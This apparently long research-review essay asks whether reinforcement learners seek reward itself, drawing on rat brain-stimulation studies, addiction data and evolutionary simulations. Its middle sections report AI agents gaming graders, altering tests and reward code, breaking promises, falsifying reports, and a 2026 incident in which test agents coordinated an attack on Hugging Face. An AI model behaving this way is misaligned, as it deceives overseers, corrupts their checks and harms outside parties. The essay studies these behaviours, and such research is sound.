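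In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), Berridge concludes that reward electrodes may have caused little pleasure, even though rats and people worked hard to turn them on. When researchers stimulated rats without making them work for it, the rats suddenly began to eat, drink, mate or care for young. Human patients reported sudden urges to drink or have sex. If the stimulation had simply given them pleasure, it is not obvious why it would have made them want other things.

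In a 2025 experiment reported in *Wanting what hurts*, David Nguyen and Berridge used a laser to stimulate neurons in rats' central amygdala when the rats encountered a metal rod that gave them an electric shock. Rats normally bury such a rod under their bedding, but these rats repeatedly approached it, climbed over a barrier to reach it, and sought out sounds and smells they associated with its shocks. The paper concludes that they probably wanted the rod itself, and that the shocks may have been as unpleasant as ever.

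According to chemicalmind, the rats could also press a lever for the same stimulation without any shock, but they preferred the rod. This would fit Byrnes's claim that learning tends to attach desire to a conspicuous thing in the world that comes just before the signal. An animal that wanted the stimulation itself should have used the lever. However, stimulating this part of the amygdala may not be very rewarding on its own, in which case the rats had little reason to press the lever.

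The reward signal is therefore not the same thing as pleasure. An agent that wanted only pleasure would leave the woman's dial alone once it knew how she felt, while one that wanted only its own reward signal might turn the dial constantly, if the current produced that signal. In surveys about Nozick's machine, people say whether they would give up other things for pleasure, which does not directly show whether they want the signal that drives their learning. Similarly, someone who keeps taking a drug after it has stopped being pleasant is not clearly a hedonist.

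### How many users become dependent

Researchers have used large surveys to estimate how often people who try a drug become dependent on it. Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994), in *Comparative epidemiology of dependence on tobacco, alcohol, controlled substances, and inhalants*, calculated what share of Americans who had used each drug had ever been dependent on it. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, used a later survey to estimate the share of users who would ever become dependent.

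| Drug | Had been dependent (1994) | Estimated lifetime risk (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | Not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The figures are approximate because they depend on people's memories and honesty, and because household surveys miss many of the worst-affected users, who may be dead, homeless or in prison. The estimates for tobacco also differ widely. But in every estimate in the table except the 2011 one for tobacco, most users of the drug do not become dependent.

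Tobacco has the highest rate in both surveys, though few people would say that a cigarette feels better than heroin. One would expect this if dependence followed "wanting" more closely than "liking". It may also reflect how people use tobacco, since a smoker can take hundreds of puffs a day, legally and cheaply, without stopping work.

### What experience adds to knowledge

Byrnes claims that experiencing a drug matters more than knowing about it. The surveys only partly support him. Nobody becomes dependent on a drug without taking it, but people who never take cocaine differ in many ways from those who do, including how much they wanted it beforehand. Animal experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters decide which animals can take the drug. Lenoir's rats initially had no preference between the levers. When only the cocaine lever worked, they came to prefer it after about ten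 days, which shows that experience gave them a new want.

Experience alone does not produce the strong wireheading drive, in which an agent cares about nothing else. Many people who try cocaine never become dependent, and rats that have taken it for weeks may still give it up for a sweet drink. Byrnes's remark that a few experiences would be enough therefore seems too strong for drugs. He could answer that cocaine only approximates wireheading and that a well-placed electrode comes closer. Mice that could stimulate their own dopamine neurons learned quickly to do so and did not tire of it, but about 40% stopped when it began to hurt.

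The commenter can point to the same animals, which often work extremely hard for reward when they get direct access to its source, sometimes at the expense of food. More than half of the Geneva mice also accepted pain for it. He could add that evolution has made sweetness and company rewarding, that these are the alternatives that protect rats from drugs, and that a learner without such innate rewards might have nothing to compete with the lever. Byrnes would agree about the innate rewards, but he would say that they belong to the reward function and that ordinary learning then turns them into wants that can compete with a drug.

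The commenter's main prediction was that a learner will want its reward signal more as it comes to understand where the signal comes from. These experiments do not test that prediction. A mouse finds the lever unusually rewarding to press, but does not know about the fibre in its brain. The woman with the electrode knew where the stimulation came from and wanted it intensely, but she had already felt its effects, so her desire may have come from that experience rather than from her understanding.

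## What do artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning seek?

Unlike a mouse, a language model (an AI system first trained to predict huge amounts of text) can read about where its reward comes from. Researchers can therefore test whether an agent that understands its reward learns to pursue reward itself. It might instead learn to pursue the outcome its designers intended, or something that accompanied reward. These aims usually lead to the same behaviour during training, so researchers have to change the situation to find out which one the agent has learned.

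### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and was the only source of reward. In every training level it lay at the far right, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still got through the levels skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one that trained it.

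They also ran an experiment close to Turner's example of the red object in a maze. Agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had predicted reward equally well in training, so the preference for colour must have come from the network's design or the way it learned.

Another game rewarded agents only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, but when the researchers made them plentiful, the agents routinely gathered every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Even these very simple learners kept pursuing a means to reward after it had stopped bringing them more reward, which psychological hedonists would not expect people to do.

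As Turner would expect, none of the agents showed signs of seeking reward itself. But they were networks that mapped screen images to moves, and they had no way to discover that a reward function existed. These results do not count against the commenter who argued with Byrnes, because his prediction was about clever learners.

Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. Varying the coin's position worked because the reward followed the coin whenever the coin and the wall were in different places. It would not help with the mother whose daughter lies to her on the phone, because her rewards depend on what she believes.

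More reward may not be the only remedy. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without any information about reward there, and claims that the agent generalised to the right goal. The agent used an algorithm designed to extend concepts to new cases, which would count as a special mechanism if ordinary RL has no equivalent.

### Cheating without wanting reward

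Reward hacking means getting reward in a way the designers did not intend. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes much the same thing as satisfying the letter of the training but not its spirit. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats wireheading as the kind of reward hacking in which an agent interferes with the measurement of its reward. An agent that exploits a bug in a game to run up points is reward hacking, but the points counter is working normally. If the agent rewrote the counter, it would be wireheading.

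Some cases are hard to classify. Africa and Ting describe a robot gripper that learned to move between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. They count this as ordinary reward hacking, though it made the camera's view misleading, much as the picture of diamonds on the lens did in the grid world of Everitt and colleagues.

Neither kind of cheating proves that an agent wants reward. A coding model may have learned to skip difficult tests simply because skipping them worked, as a person learns to jiggle a stiff key. Even an agent that edits its own reward function may have another reason. *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic paper, reported that models trained on milder forms of cheating sometimes went on to alter the code that calculated their reward. A commenter who read the samples pointed out that the code contained a function that always returned −10.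 The model typically noticed, correctly, that this looked wrong. The commenter thought that in most samples the model was doing its best with a confusing task rather than trying to raise its reward.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting gave language models direct control over their reward. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news stories in a sentence. There were three versions of the training:

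- The model answered, and its reward depended on how good the answer was.
- The model answered and then graded itself, but its reward still depended only on the answer.
- The model answered and graded itself, and the grade was its reward.

The last two versions used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the model's control over its reward and not from the act of grading. Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it was not, so the models overrated their summaries even without an incentive, but much more with one. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative when it was not.

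Llama's summaries were also less accurate when the grade was its reward. The reward rose to about 0.95, but accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in ordinary training. After each round, the training rule made the model's output more likely if its reward was above a running average of recent rewards. Once almost every answer earned nearly full marks, good summaries no longer earned more than bad ones, so training stopped favoring them. Mistral inflated its grades too, but still got about 75% of its arithmetic right.

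Africa and Ting prove that an ideal agent in this position would always give itself the top grade. But their models could have learned to do so without wanting reward or knowing that it existed. The grade was the last thing a model wrote before its reward arrived, and the training rule strengthened whatever it had written. Turner's account predicts this. To show that a model wants reward, researchers would have to change its beliefs about what earns reward and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

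### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures reward seeking in models that had learned to write code. The paper defines reward seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers.

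Højmark's team could not just ask the models about their aims, because developers can train a model to hide them. For example, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a model that exploits the biases of the systems that score it and conceals that it does so (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Højmark's team also could not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted.

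Instead, they trained copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, these described a grader that rewards a compact way of building lists in code, and users who prefer a longer loop. For another copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model had no example to imitate. The team then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

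gap = rate(grader wants compact, users want loops) − rate(grader wants loops, users want compact)

where each rate is how often that copy used the compact form. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows users has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of about zero.

The test requires the grader's preferences to conflict with the users'. In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preferences. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A model that sought to help users could likewise follow the grader because it assumed users agreed with the grader.

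To check the method, the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tried to recover each model's aim from its gaps. This worked for the grader and leadership models. The model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way and the training was too weak to change this.

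The team then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as RL went on. The balance between the other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

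Another test set honesty against success. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it could complete its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set this was reversed. These are the shares of trials in which the model broke its promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
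|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot became much more honest after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. The documents about a grader that rewards success did not make it dishonest, because it already broke its promise at about the higher rate before it read any documents. A similar pattern appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports.

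These results are the best support so far for the commenter's prediction. The models learned a fact about the source of their reward by reading, and changed their behavior without first being rewarded for the change. They did this more after more training. But the evidence comes from a single RL run and mostly from short tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks.

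Byrnes's account could also explain the results, since a grader's approval could play the same role for o3 as the visible reward button does for the AI in his story. The model would then have learned from the documents only how to get something it already sought. Højmark and colleagues do not claim to distinguish between these explanations. They count a model as reward seeking whether it seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and nobody in the experiment offered it a reward without the grader's approval.

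Some evidence suggests that models' internal representations of graders directly influence their behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has such a representation, and that suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training. In Højmark and colleagues' own tests for reward seeking, o3 snapshots wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so reading what a model writes probably misses some cases.

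### Practice at cheating

Højmark's team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problems. On short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that.

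*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, November 2025) studied reward hacking in realistic training. Højmark and colleagues cite it as evidence that models rewarded for cheating go on to misbehave in unrelated situations. They add that developers can partly prevent this by telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed, a technique called "inoculation prompting". This matters for Turner's argument because the model cheats and gets its reward with or without permission, so what it learns to seek must depend partly on how it understands its actions when it is rewarded.

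*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a similar experiment on open models, in which only some runs produced striking misbehaviour.

At Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 real training tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In simulations, it also attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The snapshot they started from never made unauthorised attacks, which shows that the training caused them. A second model given the same amount of training on tasks without loopholes would show more clearly whether the cheating was responsible.

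Hacker-Opus is closer than CoinRun's agents to the learner the commenter had in mind, but its pursuit of reward was limited. It seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sought reward beyond its current task or tried to preserve itself, so, unlike Cohen's agent, it showed no long-term goals. This may be because its training rewarded each task separately, which gave it no chance to learn to secure future rewards.

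*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research, suggests that such models could also be described as seeking apparent success. They would try to make their work look finished and correct, whether or not they had any idea of reward. The post also says that AI systems barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, though it suggests that this may have partly different causes. An agent that wanted reward and an agent that wanted to look successful would both neglect work that nobody could judge.

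### The agents that studied their scorer

An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence of what agents pursue outside a planned experiment. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer security tasks, many of which were impossible to solve as instructed. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

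Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a Redwood researcher investigated the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so they wanted to find out how to get the answers accepted anyway.

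The agents therefore appeared to seek a passing score. This is not quite the same as reward, because a benchmark usually measures a model without training it, so a good score may have led to no reward signal. An agent that wanted only the signal would have had little reason to seek a passing score, unless it thought it was still in training. But passing scores had presumably come before reward many times, and an agent that had learned to want them might pursue them even when no reward followed, as the agents in the chest game kept collecting useless keys.

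Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent that wants only its own score might still do this if it had little to lose. Other agents recruited many of these volunteers from among those with little time left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. Helping may also have been another learned aim, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases.

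The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, and caught those agents making mistakes. Reward hacking is also only one possible cause of such behaviour. Qi and colleagues call it a plausible cause based on their simulations, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause when it studied security incidents involving its own models.

### Why a language model is a poor stand-in for a child

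Byrnes's "finders keepers" argument depends on a child knowing about candy and her mother's face long before she hears of dopamine. A language model, by contrast, has read about graders, exams and reward functions before it receives its first reward, so the idea of a grader can get some of the credit from the start, as the loud noise did when Kamin's rats first met it together with the light. A model that thinks about its grader is therefore weak evidence about whether a child would come to think about her reward signal.

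The rewards also come from different sources. Food, warmth and company are rewarding throughout childhood, but a language model may have to write a program, then answer a question, then fix someone else's code, each with a different intended outcome. The grader is one of the few things these tasks share. Højmark and colleagues expect training to favour attention to the grader because it earns reward in so many situations. Cohen's video-game player was in the same position.

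Training on human text makes a model's motives harder to infer. That text includes students who cheat in exams, stories about machines that seize their own reward, and parents who would die for their children. A model could reproduce any of these attitudes without having learned it from reward. Comparing versions of a model from before and after RL removes some of this difficulty, because both were trained on the same text, but the text may still influence what the model learns from its rewards. Most models also stop learning once they are in use. A model that tampers with its score in a test ends the test with the same network it started with, so it cannot become addicted in the way Byrnes expects a learner to after trying wireheading.

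A fairer test would use an agent that planned its actions, kept learning and had not been trained on any text. Researchers could reward it for collecting coins until it did so reliably, then let it learn, without receiving any reward, that touching a wire would give it a larger reward signal. The commenter would be right if agents went to the wire as soon as they understood it, and if those with better models of the world went sooner. Byrnes would be right if agents understood the wire but kept collecting coins until they touched it by accident.

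Højmark's method could also test whether a language model seeks approval or reward. The invented documents could describe a fault that disconnected the reward from the grader's verdict, so that answers the grader rejected now earned more. A model that kept pleasing the grader would be seeking its approval, as Byrnes's AI seeks button presses. A model that began to write answers the grader would reject would be an example of the commenter's learner, which seeks the reward itself rather than the button press that normally triggers it.

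## Does caring come from evolution rather than from the individual's own learning?

Natural selection shaped the human reward function, while engineers choose the reward function of an artificial agent. Selection may also have built some human goals directly, without learning. The commenter who argued with Byrnes thinks this is why people care about the world.

### When every mistake is fatal

A commenter asked Byrnes to imagine an environment in which any mistake kills the agent. A reinforcement learner would die there before it could improve. Yet people survive near cliffs, deep water and poisonous plants. The commenter argued that evolution did most of the learning, because evolution continues when one creature dies.

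Suppose an animal must pass ten forks in a mountain path, and at each fork one of the two branches leads over a cliff. An animal that guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of arriving, and it cannot learn from its mistakes because the first one kills it. But if 10,000 animals with different inborn tendencies set out, about ten will arrive. If their young inherit exactly the same tendencies, the whole next generation will take the safe route, though none of them has learned anything about cliffs.

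The commenter argued from this kind of case that an agent's own RL can teach it only to seek reward, so it can care about the world only if it inherits that caring from a process outside itself, through its makeup or by imitation. He called these ideas tentative and wasn't sure that any of them were right.

The argument shows that an individual in such a place must start life with something useful. But the animals on the path inherit only a list of turns, and they don't have to care about anything, including their own survival. People's survival also doesn't depend on most of what they care about. A football supporter will survive her team's defeat, and a mother who fails to protect her daughter will usually survive too.

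Real environments are also rarely so unforgiving. Most mistakes near a cliff cause only a stumble or a fright. Someone who can plan, like the woman who moved her chair, can also watch a plate smash on the floor and work out what a longer fall would do to her. She needs an innate reason to care about the result, but ordinary pain may be enough.

The commenter describes evolution as a kind of RL, so it is not obvious why evolution would produce creatures that care about the world if RL within a lifetime produces creatures that care only about reward. His best answer is probably that an animal can fake its reward signal but not its survival. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on gwern.net, develops this idea by describing many systems as two learning processes, one inside the other. Real outcomes such as death or bankruptcy drive the outer process, which is slow and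 wasteful. The inner process is fast but can be badly misguided.

The essay's example is a business owner who makes millions of decisions and whose only feedback is whether the firm goes bankrupt. She cannot tell from that which decisions were bad, so she would need quicker guides, such as monthly sales. Those guides might mislead her, but bankruptcy would eventually remove the firms with the worst guides. Similarly, an animal that felt full while it was starving would leave few descendants. Selection therefore keeps drives roughly in line with what an animal needs, at least in circumstances its ancestors often met.

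Culture is the commenter's other candidate, but the essay gives reasons to doubt that it keeps people in touch with reality. Farmers get regular feedback, and their survival depends on it, so traditional farming works reasonably well. Traditional healers get much poorer feedback because many patients recover anyway, and according to the essay, hardly any of their remedies work. Large cultures often last for thousands of years while their beliefs change much faster, so there is little opportunity for selection between cultures to remove mistakes. Culture can still determine much of what people care about, but it can pass on a concern for imaginary things, such as angry spirits, as easily as for real ones, such as clean water.

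### An inherited fear and a learned route

Byrnes replied that evolution works partly through RL, as with the innate fear of heights. In the example of the mountain path, the animals would inherit a fear of edges, and each would learn for itself which branches lead to an edge. The fear is more useful than the list of turns because it also works on other mountains.

Byrnes concedes that some innate behaviour, such as vomiting, bypasses the main RL system. He also thinks innate drives affect adult desires and personality fairly predictably despite ordinary differences in upbringing, though not in extreme cases such as feral children. The commenter had also conceded earlier that RL might sometimes teach an agent to choose between futures that would feel the same. He later said he did not expect every plan for building a caring agent to fail, but he objected to plans that relied only on the agent's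 own RL.

Their larger remaining disagreement is about imitation. The commenter thinks most human learning is imitation, citing children who pick up language from their parents and friends. Byrnes distinguishes this from the way a language model imitates. In a model's first stage of training, when the next letter in the text is "a", the training makes the model more likely to write "a" in that position. A person who watches a skateboarder takes in sights and sounds, but to copy him she has to send commands to her own muscles. Byrnes sees no simple way to convert those sights and sounds into muscle commands, so he thinks she copies the skateboarder only if she wants to.

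Byrnes illustrates this with a man called Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. An onlooker learns that people who queue there get ice cream after a few minutes, but this gives her no reason to join unless she already wants ice cream, or wants to fit in or be like Ahmed. If Byrnes is right, culture can give people new goals only through wants they already have.

This explanation fits skateboarding better than accents, which children pick up from their friends without any obvious wish to. Byrnes could answer that people do not notice all their wants. But even automatic copying would not be enough to support the commenter's argument, because copying someone's behavior is different from adopting their goal. For example, a boy may lock the front door every night as his father does without caring about burglars.

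### Reward functions that evolve

Computer simulations can show what happens when selection acts only on reward functions. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes these simulations as having two loops. In the inner loop, agents learn to maximise their innate rewards during their lives. In the outer loop, selection and mutation determine the next generation's reward functions.

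Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward function for this purpose. It is the function *r* with the highest value of

E[F(h)]

Here *h* is the full history of an agent that learns from *r* throughout its life, and *F* is the fitness of that history, a stand-in for reproductive success. E is the average over the environments in which the agent might be born. The agent never sees *F* and learns only from *r*, which need not resemble *F*.

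Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 reward functions for an agent that lived on a grid of 36 squares, testing each over lives of 75,000 steps. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied from one life to the next. The agent's fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after each drink it had a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again.

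Many of these functions produced fitter agents than any function that rewarded only the absence of hunger, and all of the ones that did so penalised thirst. The best gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. The size of this gap mattered a lot. If it was too small, the agent neglected to drink, and if it was too large, the agent spent its time avoiding thirst and ate too little.

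In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) looked for rewards with an even less direct connection to fitness. They put two boxes of food on the grid. The agent had to open a box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life and held food for the next 10,000. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less when it had just opened a box. Agents with this function kept opening empty boxes throughout the first half of their lives, so they already knew where to go and what to do when the food arrived. Some other functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents did not take the time to eat.

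Their other experiment used an agent that learned a model of the world and planned with it. The agent was a bird that hunted worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors and could see a worm only when it was on the same square. After each meal a new worm appeared in a different corridor. The reward had two parts:

reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, so the second part rewards it for doing something it has not done recently. These are the average numbers of worms that birds ate in 10,000 steps:

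| Reward function | a (eating) | b (novelty) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so the bird moved at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best function found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird that cared only about worms almost starved. Its model of the world was too simple to represent a worm that moved, so it kept expecting food where it had found food before. With the best reward function, an action the bird had not taken for ten steps earned a novelty reward of 0.89, about six times the reward for eating. The bird then searched the corridors systematically and found far more worms.

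Singh and colleagues explain that the best reward differs from fitness because the agents are limited. An agent that lived long enough in a stable world, with a good enough learning algorithm, could do as well as possible with a reward for fitness alone. They cite a similar result by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that a creature that understood the world perfectly should want only to have as many descendants as possible, while one that didn't would do better if it also wanted food and sex.

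These results support Byrnes's claim that evolution can work through reward. The agents inherited a dislike of thirst, and ordinary RL taught them the way to the water. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, expects the same division in animals. Evolution can build a reward around anything that stays constant over many generations, but the individual has to learn whatever changes. A mother cannot have inherited a love of her particular daughter, who never existed before. At most, she inherited a tendency to love whichever child she had, and how a genome could specify even that is a separate problem.

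The simulations also partly support the commenter's view. The agents wanted water only because a search outside their lifetimes had found that wanting it was useful. Without that search, the agent with the most obvious reward function did very badly.

But neither man can use the simulations to settle whether selection produces creatures that care about the world. None of the agents could tamper with its own reward, so wanting water and wanting the reward for water led to the same behaviour. The bird's most valuable drive was about its own recent history rather than worms, and a bird with a machine that produced endless novel sensations might have been happy to use that instead. The team also searched through a fixed list of possible rewards, measured fitness only by food, and did not simulate births, deaths or inheritance.

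*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulated a population with births and deaths. When food was too plentiful, the reward functions stopped evolving. Rewards for less important foods were also less stable than rewards for normal food. If human drives evolved similarly, selection should have kept a parent's concern for her children much more stable than any concern for distant strangers, which would have had little effect on how many descendants she had.

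In *Habitats* (2026), evolution changes only the reward functions, and every agent with a new reward function has to learn its behaviour from scratch. This is the purest form of Byrnes's account. He and the commenter both believe some human behaviour is innate, so neither thinks people are quite like this.

### How much human caring reveals about RL

People learn from reward, and they care about many things besides reward. This looks like good evidence that RL tends to produce agents that care about the world. Two participants in another online discussion disagreed about how strong this evidence is. One argued that we should expect to see people like ourselves if RL usually leads to caring, and should be surprised to see them if it rarely does. The other pointed out that animals have gone through millions of generations of selection for pursuing external goals effectively, so they would have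 such goals whatever RL usually produced. Evolution could have selected an unusual form of RL, or combined RL with other systems.

Bayes' rule makes the disagreement precise. Compare the hypothesis that RL usually produces agents that care about the world with the hypothesis that it usually produces reward seekers. After we observe that people care about the world,

new odds = old odds × P(people care, if RL usually produces caring) ÷ P(people care, if RL usually produces reward seekers)

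The probability before the division sign is at most 1, so the evidence can multiply the odds by at most 1 divided by the other probability, which is the probability that people would care about the world even if RL usually produced reward seekers. The sceptic used 0.8 as an illustration, which gives a limit of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. (His comment attached the 0.8 to the hypothesis that RL does not usually produce reward seekers, but the limit does not follow in that case.) The proponent's own estimate was 0.2, which gives a limit of 5.

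| Chance that people would care even if RL usually produces reward seekers | Most the odds can grow | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 times | at most 56% | at most 24% |
| 0.2 | 5 times | at most 83% | at most 56% |

Human caring is almost no evidence about RL if the sceptic's figure is right, but with the proponent's figure it could move someone from uncertainty to a fairly confident belief. The sceptic thought that even 1.25 was too high. For predictions about neural networks trained by RL, which differ from brains in many other ways, he expected the odds to change by less than 10%. That would move someone from 50% to about 52% at most.

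The sceptic mentioned one way to strengthen the evidence, though he did not think the proponent had it in mind. If RL usually produced reward seekers, evolution might have avoided it, so the fact that people use RL is some evidence that it doesn't usually produce them. Suppose evolution would have been half as likely to rely on RL if RL usually produced reward seekers. The limit of 1.25 then doubles to 2.5, and the evidence can raise a probability of 50% to at most 71%. But evolution might have kept such a useful way of learning and corrected its side effects, and nobody knows how to estimate the chance of that.

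The observation is also less clear-cut than the calculation suggests. People care about reward as well as the world, as the popularity of the mood-improving pill showed. The sceptic said they seem to care about reward more than he would have guessed from the amount of RL they can do in a lifetime.

### Would selection favour a parent who cares?

The choice between 0.8 and 0.2 depends largely on whether natural selection favours creatures that care about the world over creatures that seek reward. The proponent doubted that it does. He imagined an ancestral man who cares only about rewarding feelings, such as those from eating bread, having sex, watching the birth of his son and gaining power in the tribe. The man does not care how his son is really doing, but he has learned to keep the boy safe and well fed because this brings feelings he wants. If the best way to get the rewards is to do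 the things that normally trigger them, this man will leave as many descendants as a man who loves his son.

Taking shortcuts could put the reward seeker at an evolutionary disadvantage. For example, an ancestor who preferred masturbation to sex would have had fewer children. But the proponent noted that many people still enjoy masturbation, which has always been available, so selection has not been very thorough about removing shortcuts. If the man enjoys seeing his friends succeed, he also has good reason to help them, and they lose little by keeping him as a friend, even if they notice that he does not really care about them.

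Later in the discussion, someone raised a harder case by asking whether such a man would sacrifice himself for his children. The case is harder because death ends a parent's rewards while the child's life goes on. Like the amnesia pill in the rabbit example, death prevents the person from enjoying the result.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a reward for artificial agents. At each step, the agent receives 1 for every related genotype that is alive, multiplied by its genetic similarity to the agent. Suppose a parent with this reward function also receives 1 for being alive herself, and she can save her three children only by dying. With a similarity of one half each, her children would together add 1.5 to her reward at each step if they lived.

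| | Signal the parent will receive at each later step | Score under her present reward function |
|---|---|---|
| She dies and the children live | 0 | 1.5 |
| She lives and the children die | 1 | 1 |

If the mother is a signal maximiser, she lets her children die, even though her reward function gives the right weight to their lives. If she evaluates possible futures with her present reward function, as the current-function agents described earlier do, she saves them. Selection would favour the mother who saves them, because three children carry more copies of her genes than she does. Caring about the world can therefore give a parent an evolutionary advantage over one who only wants reward.

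The advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because most dangers are not certain to kill. Suppose that a father can save his only child at a risk *p* of dying, and that a share *q* of his future reward depends on the child. If he does nothing, he keeps 1 − *q* of that reward. If he attempts the rescue, he keeps all of it with probability 1 − *p*. Even a pure reward seeker should attempt the rescue whenever *p* is less than *q*.

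Selection favours the rescue under a similar condition. By Hamilton's rule, a standard result in evolutionary biology, the benefit to the child, multiplied by the share of genes the child and father have in common, must be greater than the expected loss to the father. If the two could each expect to have the same number of children in future, this holds whenever *p* is less than one half. So a reward seeker who gets half of his future reward from his child will take exactly the risks that selection favours.

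The two kinds of parent behave differently only when death is nearly certain and the sacrifice would still increase the parent's evolutionary fitness. This can happen when a parent can save several children at once or is too old to have more. Such situations must have been rare in most lives, so selection for caring may have been weak.

A father who seeks reward might choose certain death to save his children if he expected grief to make the rest of his life worse than no life at all. But he would prefer a pill that made him forget them, because he could then survive without the grief. No ancestor had such a pill, so natural selection had little opportunity to distinguish a father who wanted his children to live from one who wanted to avoid mourning them.

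The proponent suggested two other reasons why a reward seeker might die for his child. He might have learned that high status brings reward and that such a sacrifice brings high status, or he might have acquired a drive to keep the child safe because the child's safety had often brought reward. The status explanation works only if the thought of an honourable death attracts him now, because he will not be alive to enjoy the honour. A man who acts on that thought is no longer trying to maximise his future reward. The second explanation, a learned drive strong enough to die for, is what Byrnes expects ordinary RL to produce.

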